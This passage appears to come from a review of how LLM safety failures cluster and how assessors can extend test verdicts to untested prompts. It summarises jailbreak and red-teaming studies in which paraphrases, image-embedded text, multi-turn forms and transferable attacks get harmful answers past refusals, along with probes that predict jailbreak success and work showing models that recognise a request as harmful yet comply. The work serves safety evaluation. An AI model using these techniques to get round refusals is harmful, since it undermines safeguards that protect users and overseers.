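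An earlier and larger experiment shows the same pattern. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, took 100 published harmful requests, all of which GPT-4o refused, and had a model paraphrase each about 1,000 times. For 67 of the requests, at least one plain paraphrase drew an answer that an automated judge classified as harmful. There were 22 such paraphrases per request on average, but six requests had 100 or more.

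Nobody confirmed these flips by hand, and one false alarm per 1,000 answers would be enough to produce a flip for 63 of the 100 seeds. It would not explain why 38 seeds had ten or more flips. Addepalli and colleagues also ran a control that many rewording tests lack, putting each original seed to GPT-4o 100 times with some randomness. Only three of the 100 seeds ever drew a harmful answer. The paraphrases got ten times as many tries, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the newer models had seen these published prompts in training, which would make the seeds look safer than their neighbours.

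The same calculation is possible for LEST, where each seed had about 20 eligible variants:

| Models and variants per seed | Variants that flipped | Seeds with a flip, if flips fell evenly | Seeds with a flip, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, about 20 (confirmed flips) | 0.6% | 11% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1, 25 | 5.3% | 74% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o, 25 | 4.4% | 67% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4o, 1,000 (automated judge) | 2.2% | almost 100% | 67% |

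The LEST row is the weakest evidence of gathering, because it is based on 19 flips, some seeds had many more variants than others, and the program often made one variant from another.

The type of request seems to matter more than the style of rewording. In Heverin's study, flip rates differed only slightly among the five styles but a lot among the types of request. Variants that asked for ransomware text flipped 24.0% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 16.0% with GPT-4o. For keylogger code (which secretly records typing), the rates were 9.3% and 6.7%, and for other malware code both were zero. Some of these types may contain very few seeds. Six flips among the 25 variants of a single seed would give 24%.

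Heverin's flip rates probably overstate how often rewording alone causes failure. Some variants asked for a more general or less practical version of the material, which a model may reasonably provide. Refusals that contained some useful information also counted as flips. Heverin made sure that each seed drew a refusal but does not report repeating the seeds, so some requests may have a failure probability well above zero however they are worded.

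The gathering of flips in certain requests partly helps the assessor. If a fragile request fails in about 17% of its rewordings, ten rewordings will expose it 84% of the time, so testing a modest number of rewordings for each of many requests will find most of the fragile ones. A request that passes may still be fragile, since 25 rewordings without a flip only lower the upper bound on its flip rate to 11%. These results also don't show whether the fragile requests lie close to one another and form failure regions, which takes a different kind of experiment to test.

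### Inconsistent refusals of harmless requests

A medication assistant can also do harm by refusing. If it tells one parent the right dose of paracetamol but refuses another who words the question differently, the second parent's child may go untreated. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) studies this kind of inconsistency using ParaGuard, a set of roughly 10,000 prompts made by rewording 2,000 original prompts that were meant to be harmless but to look risky.

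For each prompt that a model refused, Anonto and colleagues found the five closest prompts that it had accepted. They scored how differently the model processed the refused and accepted text, using its internal representations of the words and the probabilities it gave them. They counted a score of 0.75 or more as a severe contradiction. Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 500, but 41% of Mistral's refusals were severe contradictions, against 0.4% of Qwen's. The researchers conclude that how often a model refuses is a poor indicator of how consistently it refuses.

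That conclusion needs pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing, which the study does not ensure. A variant entered the set if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the seed's was at least 0.60. LEST required 0.85 for most of its variants, using an embedding model from the same family, and about one in ten still failed the check of intent. The share is likely to be higher at 0.60. The study also set no minimum similarity for the five accepted neighbours, so a refused question about medicines might have had a neighbour about something else.

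Loosely matched pairs can inflate the score, because it rises as the two texts become less alike. A pair of unrelated prompts can therefore look like a severe contradiction, even though accepting one and refusing the other may be consistent. The large gap between the two models also comes from a small difference in their average scores (0.737 and 0.670), because the threshold of 0.75 lies just above the higher one. The prompts were classed as harmless based on automated scores in the middle of the scale, so some refusals may have been correct. The study shows that models differ widely in how often they refuse such prompts (Llama 2 13B refused 62%). It doesn't show that they contradict themselves on rewordings, because people would first need to confirm that the paired prompts are equivalent.

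### The same request in another form

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond rewording to study requests that keep their meaning in other languages, in images or over several turns of a conversation. It defines the goal as a guarantee that a model that responds safely to one input will respond safely to every other input that has the same meaning and is equally harmful.

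The models tested, mostly from 2024, were far from this goal. Attacks in a single message succeeded 21.0% of the time on average, and equivalent attacks over several messages succeeded 24.1% of the time. The averages were similar, but results for individual requests often differed greatly between the two forms. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several messages and 8.3% only in one. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 3% of the requests when they were plain text and to 72% when they were pictures of the text, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 1% or below in both forms. An assessor could not have used one model's results to predict which form of request another model would handle badly.

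These rates may be too high because they come from an automated judge that counted any sign of compliance in any run. Some of the safe results are also doubtful, because the models understood only 3% of the instructions written in Welsh or Tamil inside an image. A model will not fulfil a request it cannot read, but that protection disappears once a later model reads better, so a safe verdict that depends on it should not carry over to the next version.

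Broomfield and colleagues also tried to make the inference easier by changing the system. Their safeguard has the model restate each input in plain English, and blocks the input if the model refuses the restatement. It cut the success rate of the two kinds of image attack that had worked best against GPT-4o from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless inputs rose from 13% to 17%. With this safeguard, whether an unfamiliar form of a request is blocked depends on how the model responds to the plain English version, and plain English is where testers have the most evidence. But the restatement is itself a rewording, so the safeguard can fail if the model loses the intent of a harmful request or doesn't refuse the new wording.

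## Testing whether failures cluster among prompts and tasks

In the rewording tests, most flips fell on a minority of requests, but those tests did not show whether the fragile requests resemble one another. An assessor can treat the verdict on a tested case as evidence about similar cases if failures cluster, but not if they are scattered at random. Software engineers studied whether failures cluster in ordinary programs decades before LLMs existed. Their results are a good place to start because many programs take numbers as inputs, and the distance between numbers is easy to define.

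### Blocks, strips and points

Three studies from 1988 to 1993 independently found that inputs that make a program fail tend to cluster, according to *Distributing Test Cases More Evenly in Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and Liu, 2008). One examined programs that decide whether to launch a missile, and another, by Bishop, programs that shut down a nuclear reactor. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) adds that most of the faults Bishop found produced failure regions (connected sets of failing inputs) with sharp edges, so an input just outside a region could be safe.

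Failing inputs can form a compact block, a narrow strip or isolated points. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports that blocks and strips are more common than points.

*Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Leung and Mak, 2004) gives an example in which the failing inputs form a strip. A program takes two numbers, x and y, between 0 and 10. It should do something only when x + y is above 4, but the programmer typed 3 by mistake. The program therefore fails whenever x + y is above 3 and no higher than 4, which is a diagonal strip across one corner of the square of possible inputs. The input (2, 2) fails, while (2.1, 2.1), right next to it, passes. The input (0.5, 3.4) is over ten times further from (2, 2) but also fails, because it lies in the same strip.

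### Why a pass makes neighbours less suspect

An invented example shows how much a passed test can reveal. Suppose users can ask a medication assistant about any whole dose from 1 to 1,000 mg. The assessor knows that the assistant fails on exactly 50 consecutive doses, but not where they begin. There are 951 possible starting points, and 50 of them would make the assistant fail at 501 mg. If each is equally likely, the chance of failure at that dose is 5.3%.

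Now the assistant answers safely about 500 mg. This rules out the 50 starting points whose row includes 500 mg. Of the 901 that remain, only one makes 501 mg fail, so the chance of failure at 501 mg drops to 0.1%. At 525 mg it drops to 2.8%. At 600 mg it rises slightly, to 5.5%, because the failing row must begin at one of the remaining starting points.

If the 50 failing doses were scattered at random instead, the safe answer at 500 mg would leave the risk at 501 mg almost unchanged at 5%. So the inference depends on the width of the failure region, which a real assessor does not know. It also assumes that one answer is enough to classify a dose as safe or failing, which is not true for an LLM.

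The same reasoning suggests that the next test should be far from the inputs that passed. Chen, Leung and Mak turned this into a method called adaptive random testing. The tester draws ten candidate inputs at random, measures how far each is from the nearest input already tested, and tests the one with the largest distance. The tester repeats this until a test fails.

Chen and colleagues tried adaptive random testing on 12 published numerical programs in which they had planted errors, and counted the tests needed to reach the first failure. It needed fewer tests than random testing for all 12 programs. For nine, it reduced the number of tests by at least a third, including one where the average fell from 1,431 to 686. For two, the reduction was less than 2%.

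Much larger savings are unlikely. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) cites an analysis showing that even a tester who knew the size, shape and orientation of the failure region would need at least half as many tests as random testing does.

A far larger study was less favourable to spreading tests out. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, objected that earlier studies had relied on simulations or on programs that failed unreasonably often. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with planted errors. With test sets of the same size, spreading the tests out was only slightly better than choosing them at random, and calculating the distances between tests took so long that random testing was usually the better use of time.

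The objection about time is weaker for LLMs, because running a prompt and judging the response usually takes much longer than calculating a distance. But text creates another difficulty, because an embedding can have more than a thousand dimensions. In simulations with one to four dimensions, Chen, Kuo and Liu found that the method chose tests near the edges of the input range more often as the number of dimensions grew, and they link this to worse detection of failures.

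### Hidden failures among prompts that passed

Broadwater and Broadwater tested neighbour reasoning on two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. They used all 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a benchmark built around risk categories from regulations and policies. For each prompt, they collected five responses, then 150 more in a separate run. A prompt is a hidden failure if its first five responses all passed but at least one of the later 150 failed.

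| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, with 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, with 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe response among 5 | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe response among 150 | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts that passed all 5 | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Hidden failures among those | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Hidden failures in the riskiest tenth | 201 of 493 (40.8%) | 40 of 561 (7.1%) |
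| Hidden failures in the other nine tenths | 589 of 4,430 (13.3%) | 174 of 5,049 (3.4%) |

Testing with five responses per prompt gave nearly the same average failure rate as testing with 150. But it identified only about half of the prompts that could produce failures for Qwen, and less than a third for Gemma.

The last two rows of the table come from ranking the prompts that had passed all of their first five trials by predicted risk of failure. To predict this risk, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a statistical model on an embedding of each prompt and 35 simple features of its text, such as length and reading level, using only the first five responses. They scored each prompt with a model trained without other prompts of the same intent. This made the test harder, since a prompt's closest neighbours often share its intent.

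Lift is the failure rate in the selected group divided by the rate among all the prompts that had passed. In the riskiest tenth, it was 2.54 for Qwen (95% interval 2.30 to 2.81) and 1.87 for Gemma (1.34 to 2.36). A tester who ran 493 randomly chosen Qwen prompts 150 times each would expect to find about 79 hidden failures. There were 201 among the 493 prompts ranked riskiest.

Similarity to failed prompts was enough to achieve most of this gain. When Broadwater and Broadwater ranked each prompt by its average similarity to the five most similar failed prompts, the lift was 2.40 for Qwen and 1.68 for Gemma. The most useful features differed between the models. The 35 text features without the embedding gave a lift of 2.48 for Qwen but only 1.12 for Gemma.

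An assessor who wants to extend a safe verdict has to look at the other nine tenths. Among the Qwen prompts outside the riskiest tenth, 13.3% still had a hidden failure, compared with 16.0% before anyone ranked them. In general, if a share b of the prompts has lift L and the overall rate is r, the rate among the rest is

r × (1 − bL) / (1 − b)

For Qwen, the failure rate among the remaining prompts is 16.0% × (1 − 0.254) / 0.9, or 13.3%. The ranking raised the yield of the search by 154% but lowered the failure rate among the remaining prompts by only about a sixth. For Gemma, that reduction was about a tenth. Clustering therefore helps testers find failures far more than it helps them show that the remaining prompts are safe.

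Some of this difference is arithmetic, because nine tenths of a group can't differ much from the whole. But a perfect ranking would have left 6.7% for Qwen and none for Gemma, whose 214 hidden failures would all have fitted into the 561 selected prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater write that a low score does not establish safety.

Errors by the automated judge are a bigger concern here than in the short test, because each prompt had 150 responses that could be wrongly flagged. Wrongly flagging one in about 860 of Qwen's safe responses, or one in about 3,900 of Gemma's, could alone produce as many apparent hidden failures as the study found. The hand check of 200 responses was too small to rule out such low error rates. False alarms would not produce any lift if they were spread evenly over the prompts, but they could if the judge tended to misread responses on certain subjects.

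The evidence also comes mainly from one benchmark. On a second benchmark of 313 prompts, Qwen had 21 hidden failures when it ran without a safety instruction, and the riskiest tenth of prompts contained three of them. This gives a lift of 1.41, but there were too few failures for it to mean much.

### When a single number decides the verdict

Arithmetic questions make it easier to see the shape of a failure region, because testers can change one number at a time and calculate the right answer. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, took templates for school word problems and made about 100,000 versions of each by varying the names and numbers. To filter out occasional slips, they counted a version as a failure only if the model's most common answer over several tries was wrong or tied. On some templates, one value of one parameter accounted for most of the failures:

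| Model | Value that most failing questions shared | Share of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 cup of water, in a ratio of sugar to water | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b (low reasoning effort) | 2/7, the fraction of balls that are blue | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 35, an area of fruit | 81% |

In one question, Jamie can juggle 168 balls, of which half are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. The correct number of blue golf balls is 24, but gpt-oss-20b calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12. In another, Katy uses teaspoons of sugar and cups of water in the ratio 15:1, for a total of 736 teaspoons and cups. The correct answer is 690 teaspoons of sugar, but the Qwen model needlessly converted the cup into 16 teaspoons and answered 360.

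If each question is a point whose coordinates are its names and numbers, these failures form a thin strip in which the fraction is fixed at 2/7 and everything else varies. A question about a different juggler with a different number of balls can be far from Jamie's and still lie in the strip. Jamie's own question with another fraction is almost identical to the original but lies outside it. An embedding would probably place Jamie's two questions closer together than the two that fail, even though Jamie's two can get opposite verdicts.

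The table gives percentages of failures, not of questions. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of the questions from a template, and 2/7 is one of 20 equally common fractions. If 82% of the failures involve 2/7, the model still fails on only about 1.6% of the questions with 2/7. Something else in the question must matter too. Gemini's mistake, for example, was in multiplying 35 by 43, so the failure may depend on both numbers.

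An assessor who suspects strips should test every value of each parameter rather than infer the results for values in between. But one question per value would not be enough. In the example with a 1.6% failure rate, the assessor would need about 180 different questions containing 2/7 to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

Not all failures were so concentrated. Kim and colleagues scored how unevenly failures were spread over a parameter's values, from 0 for a perfectly even spread to near 1 when almost all failures fall on very few values. On the template with the area of fruit, Gemini's highest score was 0.98, but on another template, where it failed 2.6% of the time, its highest was only 0.21. Failures tended to be more concentrated where they were rarer. They also became more concentrated as the number of tries in the vote increased, so the failures that users see in single responses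 are probably more scattered.

Kim and colleagues used this concentration of failures to estimate failure rates with fewer questions. Their method learns which values cause failures, samples those values more often, and corrects the estimate for the extra sampling. With Gemini, it needed up to 156 times fewer questions than uniform sampling to reach the same precision on the fruit template. On the template with scattered failures, it needed almost as many questions as uniform sampling. The study tested small models on arithmetic, so it shows that LLM failures can form strips, but not how often unsafe answers do.

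### Clusters that need the answer first

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searches for questions that an LLM gets wrong, sometimes by moving to new topics and sometimes by varying a question it has already tried, and then groups the failures by type. Embeddings of the prompts alone are poorly suited to this grouping because they tend to sort failures by topic, which mixes different kinds of mistake. For example, two failed chemistry questions might be grouped together even if the model misread one and miscalculated in the other.

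They therefore embedded each question together with a description of what the model got wrong, which a second LLM writes after comparing the model's answer with the correct one. Failures with a similar cause are then more likely to be close together in the embedding.

These clusters can't predict whether the model will fail on an untested case. The assessor needs both the model's answer and the correct answer to place a question in a cluster, and anyone who has both already knows whether the model failed. Without them, the assessor has only the embedding of the prompt, which mostly reflects the topic.

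The clusters may still suggest a hypothesis about new cases. The system also writes a short description of each type of failure. To find where a type stops, it pairs failures at the edge of a cluster with the closest questions the model got right. An assessor could use a description to write new questions and test the model on them. If the model fails as predicted, the description has some value beyond the cases it came from.

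When the system started from questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Grok-4.1-fast answered 53% of the generated questions correctly, even though the search favoured questions whose variations had led to failures.

### A map made of worst cases

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the bolder claim that the vulnerabilities of LLMs form extended, continuous regions. They mapped three models (Llama-3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5-Mini), each on a grid of 625 cells. One axis is how indirect a request is, and the other is how much authority the user claims. On the Llama map, almost every cell the search reached is unsafe.

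This way of making the maps would produce red areas even if failures were scattered. The search creates new prompts from those already on the map, for example by rewording one or combining two. Many prompts in neighbouring cells are therefore derived from one another or from the same earlier prompt, and may fail because of something carried over. The map would look different if testers had written new prompts for each cell from scratch.

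Each cell also keeps only the worst prompt found for it. The search made 15,000 attempts on each model and filled 394 cells for Llama, or about 38 attempts per filled cell. If only 5% of the prompts in every cell were unsafe, and the attempts were spread evenly and independently, the chance of finding at least one unsafe prompt in a cell would be 1 − 0.95^38, or 86%. The map would then be mostly red, although 19 out of 20 prompts got a safe answer. One failure is enough to turn a cell red, so a red cell does not show that another prompt from the same cell will probably fail.

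The maps also do not test whether the space is continuous. Munshi and colleagues list continuity as an assumption, and they build it in by placing prompts on only two axes, how indirect a prompt is and what authority it claims. A request for malware and a request for hate speech can share a cell if they match on both. Even on these axes, the map for GPT-OSS-20B is fragmented, with safe and unsafe cells next to each other, and the search left almost two thirds of it empty.

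Keeping the worst case for each cell makes a safe result more informative, because a cell counts as safe only if no attempt there went badly. None of GPT-5-Mini's cells scored above 0.5, the threshold for an unsafe response. However, the highest score was exactly 0.50 for Munshi and colleagues' own search and for each of the three other methods they ran on this model, so the ceiling may come partly from how the judges scored responses.

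### Choosing tests that differ from earlier ones

If LLM failures cluster as software failures do, testers should find them sooner by choosing prompts that differ from one another. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) used a form of adaptive random testing on 46 prompt templates for tasks such as logic puzzles and sorting reviews. At each step, they took a sample of the remaining inputs and ran the one furthest from those already chosen. They compared several distance measures by how early failures turned up with each.

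The distance measure that worked best in the adaptive method was based on file compression. If two texts have a lot in common, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone, so they count as close under this measure. Choosing tests this way improved the early-detection score by an average of 7% over random order, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). Choosing them by the distance between sentence embeddings was not significantly better than random.

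Scores varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Random order scores about 50. On a task about following directions, compression scored 83 and embeddings scored 49. Embeddings did better at sorting encyclopedia entries, with 67 against 52 for compression, but scored only 26 on counting objects. In the counting task, the failing inputs were close to inputs the method had already chosen, so they came up late, and a tester who trusted the embeddings would have skipped them.

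Embeddings did help to find failures in the Broadwater study, but Broadwater and Broadwater looked for prompts near known failures, while Yoon and colleagues looked for inputs far from earlier tests, whether those had passed or failed. In a variant, Yoon and colleagues measured distance only from inputs that had passed, which allowed new tests to come close to known failures. With the compression measure, this improved the score on 32 of the 46 tasks, but by only about 1% on average. A nearby failure seems to be a better reason to test a case than a nearby pass is to skip it, although the two studies used different models and kinds of task. Embeddings also describe the text rather than what the tested model does with it, which is a reason to look at internal representations instead.

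Another approach is to describe each test by its features and search for combinations that cause failures. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) used features such as a request's subject, politeness and misspellings. Their program makes new tests by combining and altering the features of tests on which the system did badly. They ran over a million tests on five systems, including assistants for cars and chatbots given unsafe requests. In nearly all of the 18 set-ups, the guided search found substantially more failures than random testing, so failures must share features that a search can use to find more of them.

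When Sorokin and colleagues also rewarded tests for differing from earlier failures, the search found fewer failures but more types of failure on all five systems. Without that reward, the search kept returning to the areas that had already produced the most failures. The earlier version of their method, described in *STELLAR* (2026), had no such reward but still covered up to 98% of the known failure types on GPT-5-Chat. Random and combinatorial testing occasionally matched its coverage, mostly on weaker models whose failures were easy to trigger.

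An assessor therefore needs to decide what a search is for. A search that concentrates on known problems is useful for showing developers what to fix, while one that rewards variety is better for finding out whether there are other kinds of failure. With either search, the share of tests that fail does not estimate how often the system will fail in use, because the search favours tests that are likely to fail.

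### Finding known patterns automatically

Testers can miss a cluster of failures. To measure how often this happens, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, 2025) started with known clusters. They took questions that people had labelled by subject or by school maths skill, and picked out the labels on which a model got at least a third of the answers wrong. They then checked whether automatic methods could find these clusters without the labels.

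Such patterns existed, but they covered only part of the errors. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five weak skills that together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, the stronger model, had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. Avoiding problems that need this skill would still leave nearly nine tenths of GPT-4o's errors.

The simplest method was to show an LLM all the failed questions and ask what they had in common. Another LLM scored how well each description matched the known pattern, from 1 to 5. According to Stringham and colleagues, a description that scores 4 usually has enough detail to be useful, while one that scores 3 often leaves out something important. The simple method scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and dataset. An earlier method, which first grouped the questions by their embeddings, never scored above 3.3.

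People can misapply even a good description of a model's failures to new cases. Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people descriptions of a model's strengths and weaknesses, then asked them to judge when to rely on it for test questions. Afterwards, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating its failures. But the participants' accuracy fell on four of the 15 groups of questions, and on moral scenarios it dropped from 64% to 12%. Stringham and colleagues think the participants applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions did not clearly fit. An assessor who uses a failure pattern to sort untested cases can make the same mistake, and should first try the sorting on cases whose verdicts are already known.

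## Testing whether a model's internal representations predict its failures

An assessor with access to the tested model can compare its internal representations of prompts instead of comparing their text. As the juggling questions showed, a model can treat two prompts differently even when they are worded almost identically. It may also process an English request and its Welsh translation in much the same way, although they share almost no words.

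An LLM processes a prompt in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every token (a word or word fragment) in the prompt. These lists are the model's internal representations. The model computes the start of its answer from the list for the last token, which draws on all the earlier tokens. Anything in the prompt that affects the answer must affect these numbers first, so together they must contain the information that separates prompts the model will fail on from prompts it will pass. Experiments are needed to show whether a simple method can find that information.

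### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that makes predictions from internal representations. To build one for the medication assistant, the assessor would take four steps:

1. Run the assistant on the tested prompts and save the list of numbers for each prompt's last token, at a chosen layer.
2. Label each list with the verdict on the assistant's answer.
3. Fit a classifier that gives high scores to the lists from failing prompts and low scores to the rest.
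4. Run the assistant on a new prompt, save its list in the same way, and compute the score.

The most common classifier is logistic regression:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of numbers, w contains one weight for each number, and b is a constant. Prompts with similar lists get similar scores, so a probe relies on the premise that prompts the model represents alike tend to get the same verdict. The weights determine which differences between two lists matter, and they are fitted to the verdicts. Fitting therefore makes the selection that Goodman said similarity requires.

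The third step requires examples of failure, and the invented test produced none. They would have to come from another source, such as adversarial prompts, and the probe trained on them would then have to generalise to ordinary questions.

Researchers often report a probe's AUC. This is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case, such as a failing prompt, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

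### Leaving out a whole kind of prompt

Assessors usually hold back a random fifth of the prompts and test the probe on those. These come from the same sources as the rest, so the test shows only how well the probe handles new prompts of familiar kinds. An assessor who wants to extend a verdict to a new kind of prompt has to leave one whole kind out of the fitting and test the probe on it.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) fitted probes to tell malicious requests from harmless ones, using 17 datasets and leaving out each in turn. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in the usual check and 0.912 on the left-out datasets, so the share of pairs (one malicious request and one harmless) that the probe ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, the AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.165.

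The gap may arise partly because a probe can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset is enough to label those prompts correctly. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the same internal representations 89% of the time. But a gap of 12.5 points remained on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, and seven standard remedies failed to close the overall gap.

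The phrasing of a request can also cause a probe to misclassify it. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models, using one malicious and one harmless dataset at a time. The probes were over 98% accurate on familiar data but detected between 0% and 43% of the requests in two new malicious datasets. The researchers then made malicious requests harmless while keeping their sentence structure, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The probes still classed 63% to 92% of these as malicious, but classed most of them correctly after the researchers paraphrased them. A basic classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, so high accuracy there is poor evidence that a probe detects anything beyond wording.

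More varied fitting data seems to help, but unevenly. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B on the same two collections of harmful requests, with different classifiers:

| Data used to fit the probe | AdvBench requests recognised | HarmBench requests recognised |
|---|---|---|
| One malicious dataset (ForbiddenQuestions) and one harmless | 15.2% | 7.5% |
| One malicious dataset (BeaverTailsEval) and one harmless | 41.7% | 29.0% |
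| 16 datasets, malicious and harmless | 90.8% | 42.8% |

An assessor who had checked the last probe only on AdvBench would have expected far too much of it on HarmBench.

Changing what the model does just before the measurement can also improve transfer. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) added a short instruction after each request, asking the model to classify it. This raised the AUC on unseen datasets in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, with an average gain per model of up to about 4 points. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". The length of an input can matter as much as its subject. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that existing probe designs transferred poorly from short inputs to long ones, and they had to develop new designs.

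### Recognising harm and refusing are separate

These probes classify the request, but a safety verdict concerns the answer. The distinction matters because a model may recognise a request as harmful without refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

They compared internal representations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because the chat format adds markers. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful requests it refused. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to the harmless requests it answered. Two requests can therefore have similar representations at the end of the request even though the model refuses one and answers the other, while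 a measurement a few tokens later separates them.

An intervention by Zhao and colleagues supports this reading. When they shifted the representations of harmless requests in the direction associated with harm, the models classified the requests as potentially harmful. Shifting them in the direction associated with refusal tended to produce refusals, but when asked, the models generally still classified the requests as harmless.

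*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found a similar split in a small experiment on a medical LLM. Signs of concern appeared while the model was reading 17 of the 20 harmful requests and none of the 20 harmless ones. The model answered six of those 17 and refused the other 11, as well as the three harmful requests for which no signs of concern appeared. Signs of refusal mostly emerged only once it began to write.

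The right answer can differ in the same way from the answer a model gives. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that judged 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. It said yes every time and was right in half the cases, although its internal representations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions. A probe fitted to the correct answers could identify the valid conclusions and still fail to predict what the model would say. An assessor should fit the probe to whether the model's own answers were correct.

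The assessor also cannot assume that the same place or signal will work in every model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) traced what influences refusal in four open models. Refusal in OLMo-3 depended mainly on a narrow signal of harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, it drew on moral content more broadly, and GPT-OSS-20B could reverse a refusal during its written reasoning. The detailed causal test covered only OLMo-3 and used 42 pairs of matched requests.

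### Predicting the verdict before the answer

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 attempts to get harmful answers from five open models, using 35 types of attack. They fitted probes that used the model's activations at the prompt's last token to predict whether each attempt would succeed. For types of attack included in the fitting data, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

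They then took the ten most successful types of attack and trained probes with one type left out at a time. Average accuracy on the missing type was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety training, for which the probes transferred better. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks work through different features of the prompt. The probes may also have learned to recognise the type of attack, much as Fomin's could recognise datasets. On Gemma-7B, for instance, the median type succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 35%, so recognising the type would help a probe to predict the outcome, but only for types in its training data.

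After the model had written one token, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSight*, predicted whether the finished answer would be harmful. They report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both missed failures and false alarms. In the version they use, a predictor that calls every answer safe can score almost 50.

| Tested model | F1 on the dataset used for fitting | Average F1 on four other datasets |
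|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 to 79 | 42 to 59 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 to 83 | 59 to 72 |

The method transferred better than three rival methods, but for Llama it lost most of its advantage over labelling every answer safe. Some of the higher scores are also fragile. Qwen3-8B's best result, an F1 of 83.06 with 98.94% accuracy, is exactly what the probe would score on 94 answers if only one were harmful and it flagged that answer and one safe answer.

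Ordinary errors are easier to study, because a program can check the answers to maths and coding problems. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used probes on a model's internal representations, before it wrote anything, to predict whether it would succeed. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on maths problems, the probe's AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used the question's words and 0.61 for one that used only its length. This is good evidence that a model's internal state can predict its failures better than the question's text can. On coding problems, however, the word-based classifier slightly outperformed the probe for one model (0.83 against 0.81).

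The probes became less useful as the model reasoned more. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate on maths from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible classifier brought the AUC back up to 0.76. Long reasoning may also leave more of the outcome undecided when the prompt ends, which would seriously limit the use of these probes on current models. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe fitted on maths would work on code.

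An alternative is to read the internal state while the model writes, but how well this works also depends on the model. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) examined answers in which a model gets stuck repeating itself. Probes gave warning before most of these loops on the Apertus and Llama models, typically 137 to 232 tokens ahead, but found no clear advance signal on Mistral.

### Attacks that work on similar models

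If failures depend on how a model represents prompts, models with similar representations should fail on the same prompts. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The study judged ten responses from each model to each of 10,329 adversarial prompts.

To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 other prompts closest to each one in each model's internal representations. The models' similarity is the number of neighbour pairs that appear in both models divided by the number that appear in at least one. If the models agreed on 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, their similarity would be 50/150, or 0.33.

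The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Attacks never transferred poorly between highly similar models, though they transferred well between some dissimilar ones. The link between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

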